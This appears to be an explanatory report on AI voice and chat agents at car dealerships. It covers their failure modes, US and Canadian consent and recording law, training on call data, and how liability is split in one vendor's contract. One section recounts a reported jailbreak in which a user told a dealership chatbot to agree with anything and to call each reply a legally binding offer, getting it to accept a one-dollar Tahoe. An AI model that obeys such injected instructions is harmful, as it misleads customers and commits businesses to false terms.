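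Total dealership employment is too broad a measure to show what happened to the employees who answered the calls. Franchised dealers employed 1.12 million people in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Collision Repair Mag. If the average dealership has two BDC employees, roughly as Norm Reeves does, there are about 34,000 in the country, or 3% of the total. If a quarter of those jobs were cut, total employment would fall by less than 1%.

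More useful data exist but aren't public. NADA's 2026 workforce report, which it sells to members for $795, uses more than 253,000 payroll records from 2025 to show pay and turnover for more than 60 job titles. With the underlying records and a list of dealerships that use AI agents, a researcher could compare changes in BDC headcount, hours and hiring at those dealerships with changes at similar ones without the software.

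## What can go wrong, and what does the law require?

An AI agent can tell customers their car is ready when it isn't, book a visit the workshop has no room for, or lose a caller while transferring the call to an employee. Most of these mistakes waste time or cost the dealership a sale, but a few endanger a driver, expose private information or leave the dealership owing money. Numa concedes in its buyer's guide that every AI voice system fails, and advises dealers to ask each vendor for an example of a failed call.

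### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | Usual cause | Who suffers most | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated repair status | nobody has updated the repair order | the owner | give the time of the last update |
| Wrong price, recall or warranty answer | the model fills a gap in the records | the owner, sometimes other drivers | answer only from official records |
| Booking the workshop can't honor | the calendar doesn't match real capacity | the owner and the service advisor | check the next day's bookings |
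| Failed handoff | no employee picks up | callers with difficult problems | a callback with a name and a deadline |
| Private detail given to the wrong caller | the agent relies on the phone number | the customer whose record it is | a second identity check |
| Outage | the agent, phone line or DMS stops working | everyone who calls | a tested fallback |

If a repair status is outdated, an agent can send an owner to pick up a car that isn't ready. Hodges tells dealers to check the quality of their DMS data before they install an agent. The agent could also say when the repair order was last updated, or ask the advisor before it answers.

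Wrong answers about recalls are the most dangerous. If the agent can't find a recall and tells the owner there isn't one, the owner may keep driving with a faulty airbag. The agent should look up the vehicle identification number in the carmaker's records and pass the call to an employee if the lookup fails. It should also look up prices and warranty coverage, and pass the call on if it can't find them. Limiting the agent to prices retrieved from the dealership's list prevents it from inventing one, though the list may still be wrong.

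Numa's buyer's guide calls it a warning sign when a system books appointments from a fixed template without access to the workshop's real capacity. A live calendar prevents most impossible bookings, but a technician may still call in sick. An advisor who reviews the next day's appointments in the afternoon can warn customers before they take a morning off work.

Failed handoffs hurt the callers who most need a person, since the agent handles the easy calls itself. Hodges blames some of the trouble on dealers who never decide which calls the agent should pass on. The agent then transfers too many calls or keeps some it should have passed on. A manager should count only the transfers that an employee answered.

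A phone number doesn't prove who is calling. A former partner on the same phone plan could learn that the car is at the dealership and when the owner will collect it. Fraudsters can also fake a customer's number. A code sent by text would stop the fraudster but perhaps not the former partner, so customers should be able to put a password on their record.

In June 2024, a cyberattack on CDK left thousands of dealerships without their DMS, many for about two weeks, and employees wrote repair orders by hand. An agent can still answer the phone when the DMS is down, but it should only take messages. If the agent itself fails, a store that uses it for missed calls goes back to voicemail, while a store where it answers every call needs the phone company to send callers straight to employees.

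Dealers can't count on compensation for an outage. Numa doesn't promise uninterrupted service in its *Terms of Service* (2026), and it reserves the right to change or discontinue the product without notice, though it would refund charges for service it didn't provide. Dealers who connect Numa to Reynolds and Reynolds would also lose the right to use that connection if Numa's agreement with Reynolds ended.

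### A one-dollar Tahoe and a bereavement fare

In December 2023, software engineer Chris White noticed that the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, ran on ChatGPT. White asked it to write code, and it did. Screenshots spread, and other people began to test the bot, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Bakke first instructed the bot to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, and then proposed the price.

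Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* and Business Insider both reported that the offer wasn't binding. Neither cited a ruling, and no court seems to have considered the question, but they are very likely right. Under contract law, an offer generally binds a seller only if a reasonable person would believe that the seller meant it. Bakke could hardly have believed that, because he had dictated the bot's words.

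The vendor, Fullpath, shut the bot down on the Watsonville site, and the dealership dropped it entirely, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said the bot had resisted most attempts to mislead it. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that it often refused. Horwitz also said normal shoppers ask, for example, what to do when their brake light comes on. A wrong answer about a brake light could do far more harm than the Tahoe joke.

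*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a British Columbia tribunal decision, recounts how Jake Moffatt looked for a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot answered that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

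Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it hadn't. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another, and had lost money by doing so. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the airline owed the C$650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

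The cases differ mainly in whether the customer could reasonably believe the bot. Most mistakes at a dealership would be more like Air Canada's. Suppose an agent tells an owner that the warranty covers a brake repair, and the owner, with no reason to doubt it, approves the work and gets a $600 bill. The loss may still be smaller than the bill, since Rivers compared the price paid with the market value. If other garages charge $450 for the same work, the owner might recover only $150.

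The decision has limited legal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, as Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* notes, and its rulings don't bind American courts. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that produces its terms might do better.

Utah and California have since ruled out the airline's main argument. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of violating consumer protection rules can't defend itself by blaming generative AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law, passed in 2025 and effective 1 October 2026, prohibits dealers from misrepresenting a vehicle's cost or availability. It would presumably cover what their AI agents tell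 buyers.

### Consent for calls and texts

The main American law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. It restricts the calls a business makes, so it requires a dealership to get customers' consent before an agent calls them about recalls or declined repairs, but not for an agent that only answers the phone.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, confirmed in its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) that the limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices cover AI voices. The limits apply even if a dealership employee controls the AI voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The call must also identify the business responsible, and a marketing call must include a way to opt out, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated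 Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains.

The consent a dealership needs depends on the purpose of the call.

| What the agent does | Consent under the FCC's rules |
|---|---|
| answers a customer's call | none |
| calls with an AI voice to report that the car is ready | consent, which customers usually give by leaving their number for updates |
| calls with an AI voice to sell a repair the owner declined | written consent with a signature |
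| calls with an AI voice about a recall and adds an offer | written consent, because the offer makes it marketing |

The written agreement must clearly authorize marketing calls that use an artificial voice, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC's Final Rule on Consent Kills One-to-One Consent Requirement* (2025). The FCC had also wanted buyers to consent separately to each company that might call them, but a federal appeals court threw out that rule in January 2025. A buyer who fills in a form on a car-shopping site can therefore still consent to calls from several dealers at once.

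Courts no longer agree that marketing calls need written consent. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest*, a case about prerecorded calls to a pest-control customer. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the TCPA requires only express consent for any type of prerecorded call. The customer had given the company his cellphone number, and the calls were about renewal inspections, according to Olshan's *Giving Your Phone Number Can Now Count as "Express Consent"* (2026). He had also renewed his plan for years without objecting to the calls.

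A dealership's service customers are in much the same position, so the ruling helps dealers in Houston but doesn't protect those in Los Angeles. The FCC's regulation still applies where courts haven't rejected it, because the court didn't strike it down, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*. A federal trial court in Maryland has followed the Texas ruling, according to Perkins Coie's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*, and others may too. Until they do, a dealer group with stores in several states is safest getting written consent, which it could collect when the customer signs the repair order.

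Texts are less risky for dealers. The TCPA's consent rule covers texts from an autodialer, which the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) defines as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts specific customers listed in a DMS probably isn't an autodialer. Do-not-call rules can still apply to marketing texts, but courts are narrowing those rules too. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held in 2026 that texts aren't "telephone calls" when customers sue over do-not-call violations, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

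The rules on opting out changed on 25 November 2026. The law firm Wiley describes them in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). A business can now treat a "stop" reply to an informational message as covering only that category of information, so a customer who opts out of repair updates may still get appointment reminders. A "stop" in reply to marketing ends all marketing that requires consent. Businesses that clearly disclose a single method of opting out, such as a text reply or a website, can ignore requests made in other ways. NADA was among the groups that supported a single method, according to the FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

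When a customer opts out, Numa stops sending messages but leaves the dealership to update its own records. If the DMS later sends a new record that still lists the customer as willing to receive messages, Numa follows the DMS. A customer could therefore text "stop", hear nothing for a month and then get another offer because nobody at the dealership changed one field in the DMS.

Customers can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Telemarketing disputes helped push consumer protection suits in federal courts to a ten-year high in 2025, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in Texas against law firms accused of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

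### Who is listening to the call?

Federal law and most states let a business record a call if one participant agrees, and the business can be that participant. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. Its Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. The act can also apply when a dealer in another state records a customer in California.

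Recent suits under the act target the AI vendor as well as the business. A dealership is a party to its own calls, so it can't be eavesdropping on them, but a software company that listens in might count as an outsider. Some judges treat the vendor as the business's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others treat the vendor as an outsider if it is able to use the conversation that way, whether or not it does.

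In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies sued over Google's AI software for call centers. A federal judge let the case continue in February 2025 because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls to train its models. *Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to Numa's business. ConverseNow's voice assistant took a customer's phone order for Domino's, and another federal judge let that case continue in August 2025. In these rulings, neither judge found that the company had broken the law.

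Numa is more exposed to this argument than a vendor that promises not to use calls for itself, because Numa's terms let it use customers' conversations to improve its AI. The simplest protection is an announcement at the start of the call that a software company's AI is answering and recording. Employees need to make a similar announcement when they call customers, because Numa's Call Intelligence product also records outbound calls. Numa has advertised that product as helping with compliance, but its terms require the dealership to give notice and get consent.

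The announcement can also tell callers that they are talking to a machine. No general federal law requires this on an ordinary service call, and state laws differ. In Utah, a business must answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. A 2025 Maine law requires a clear notice if a chatbot, including one that speaks, could make a reasonable customer believe it is human. California's 2019 law covers bots that deceive people online to sell something, so it could apply to a dealership's web chat but not to its phone line. A dealer group could satisfy all three laws by telling customers at the start of each conversation that they are talking to AI.

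### Did anyone agree to the training?

When Numa raised money in 2024, AIM Research asked whether dealerships knew that their data trained Numa's models. Roumeliotis replied that the system depended on continuous feedback between dealerships, customers and the AI. He added that Numa aimed to improve customers' experience and respected its relationships with dealerships, but he gave no details about consent.

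Under the Numa terms that took effect on 10 May 2026, dealerships acknowledge that the service "includes training our AI model to improve the Service" and grant Numa a license to use calls, texts, recordings and transcripts for that purpose. Dealerships accept these terms by continuing to use the product, so some may have agreed without reading them. The terms don't show what dealerships had agreed to in 2024.

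The license lasts as long as the contract, and Numa promises to remove a dealership's content on written request. That promise doesn't cover what its models have already learned, and Numa keeps ownership of the models. A dealership that leaves Numa may therefore have helped train an agent that a nearby competitor now uses.

Customers never sign Numa's terms. They could read Numa's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which says the company uses personal information to "analyze and improve" its services and uses AI to process messages, but doesn't mention training a model. The policy was last updated in May, but it still gives takeout orders as an example of what the AI handles, and one clause refers to "Beyond Menu's services", apparently left over from another company's text. Few customers would find the policy before calling a dealership, and those who did would learn little about what happens to the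 recording of their call.

Whether customers have agreed therefore depends mostly on what the dealership tells them. Numa requires dealerships to post a privacy policy that mentions sharing data with service providers, and to get any consent the law requires. Most people told that a call is recorded "for quality purposes" probably wouldn't think of AI training.

Other vendors' terms differ. The *Terms of Service* of Toma, a competitor, allow it to train its models on web chats, while DealSmart AI promises in its *Terms* not to train AI models on data about dealerships' customers. Evidently a vendor can sell such a product without the right to train on customer data, so dealers who object to granting that right can cite DealSmart AI's terms when they negotiate.

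### Keeping customers' data safe

Car dealers count as financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act because they arrange loans and leases, so they must follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule. The rule requires a written security program, a qualified person in charge of it, encryption and, for most systems, a login that takes more than a password. Dealers with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Since May 2024, dealers have also had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that exposed the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers.

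The rule protects information about finance customers. It may not cover someone who has only paid cash for an oil change, but the DMS holds records on both groups, and an agent connected to it may be able to access both.

A dealership remains responsible for the data when a vendor handles it. It has to choose vendors that can protect the information, put security duties in the contract and check on the vendors periodically. Numa agrees to maintain a security program and to fill in a questionnaire from the dealer once a year. Its security clause sets no deadline for telling the dealer about a breach. A dealer would want one, because it can't warn customers until it knows about the breach.

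### What changes in Canada

Canada's anti-spam law, CASL, requires texts and emails that promote a product to have the recipient's consent, identify the sender and include a way to unsubscribe. A purchase gives the dealership implied consent for two years, and an inquiry gives it six months. Recall and warranty notices don't need consent if they contain only that information. Penalties for a company can reach C$10 million per violation.

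Live voice calls fall under separate telemarketing rules, which are stricter than the Texas ruling. A business needs express consent before an automatic system makes a sales call with a recorded or synthesized voice, even if it has served the customer before. This rule would probably cover an agent that calls to sell new tires.

Canada's criminal law allows recording a conversation with one participant's consent. But under the federal privacy law, PIPEDA, a business generally has to tell customers that it is recording and why, and get their consent. If it will also use the recordings to train an AI model, it should tell them that too. PIPEDA also requires companies to report breaches that create a real risk of significant harm, however few people they affect. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own privacy laws for businesses.

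### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Numa's contract assigns most of the legal work to the dealership.

| Duty | Dealership | Numa |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for calls and texts | obtains it, stores it and identifies marketing | stops messages after an opt-out |
| Notice of recording and AI | gives it | none in the contract |
| Accuracy of answers | decides whether to rely on recordings and transcripts | provides AI output "as is" |
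| Data security | oversees Numa and its own systems | maintains a security program |
| Canadian anti-spam law | complies and covers Numa's losses if it doesn't | none specific in the contract |

This division makes some sense because the dealership meets the customer and can ask for a signature. But Numa is better placed to design the announcement and to block a marketing call when no consent is on file, and the contract doesn't require it to do either.

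These terms also don't bind the customer. An owner who gets a wrong answer about a warranty can complain to the dealership, which can't point to "as is" in a contract the owner never saw. The contract also can't stop a customer from suing Numa directly, and determines only which company pays afterwards.

Numa agrees to cover claims by outsiders if it exposes personal information by breaching the contract. But it caps its total liability related to the service, with no exception for those claims, at $20,000 or the fees it received from the dealership over the previous 12 months, whichever is larger. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

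Suppose a store pays $2,000 a month and uses an AI voice to call 1,000 past customers about repairs they declined, without written consent. Outside the states where courts have relaxed the rule, the customers could claim

1,000 × $500 = $500,000,

or up to three times as much if the store knew what it was doing. Numa's limit would be $24,000, and it would probably owe nothing, because obtaining consent was the store's job. If the customers sued Numa as well, the store would have to pay for Numa's defense.

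Numa also carries at least $5 million of cybersecurity insurance and will add a dealership to the policy on request. The policy may cover as little as $5 million for all claims in a year combined, so a breach affecting many of Numa's 1,500 dealerships could quickly use up that coverage. A large dealership group may be able to negotiate a higher limit before signing. A single store has less bargaining power, but it can ask its own insurer whether it is covered for calls made by an AI agent.
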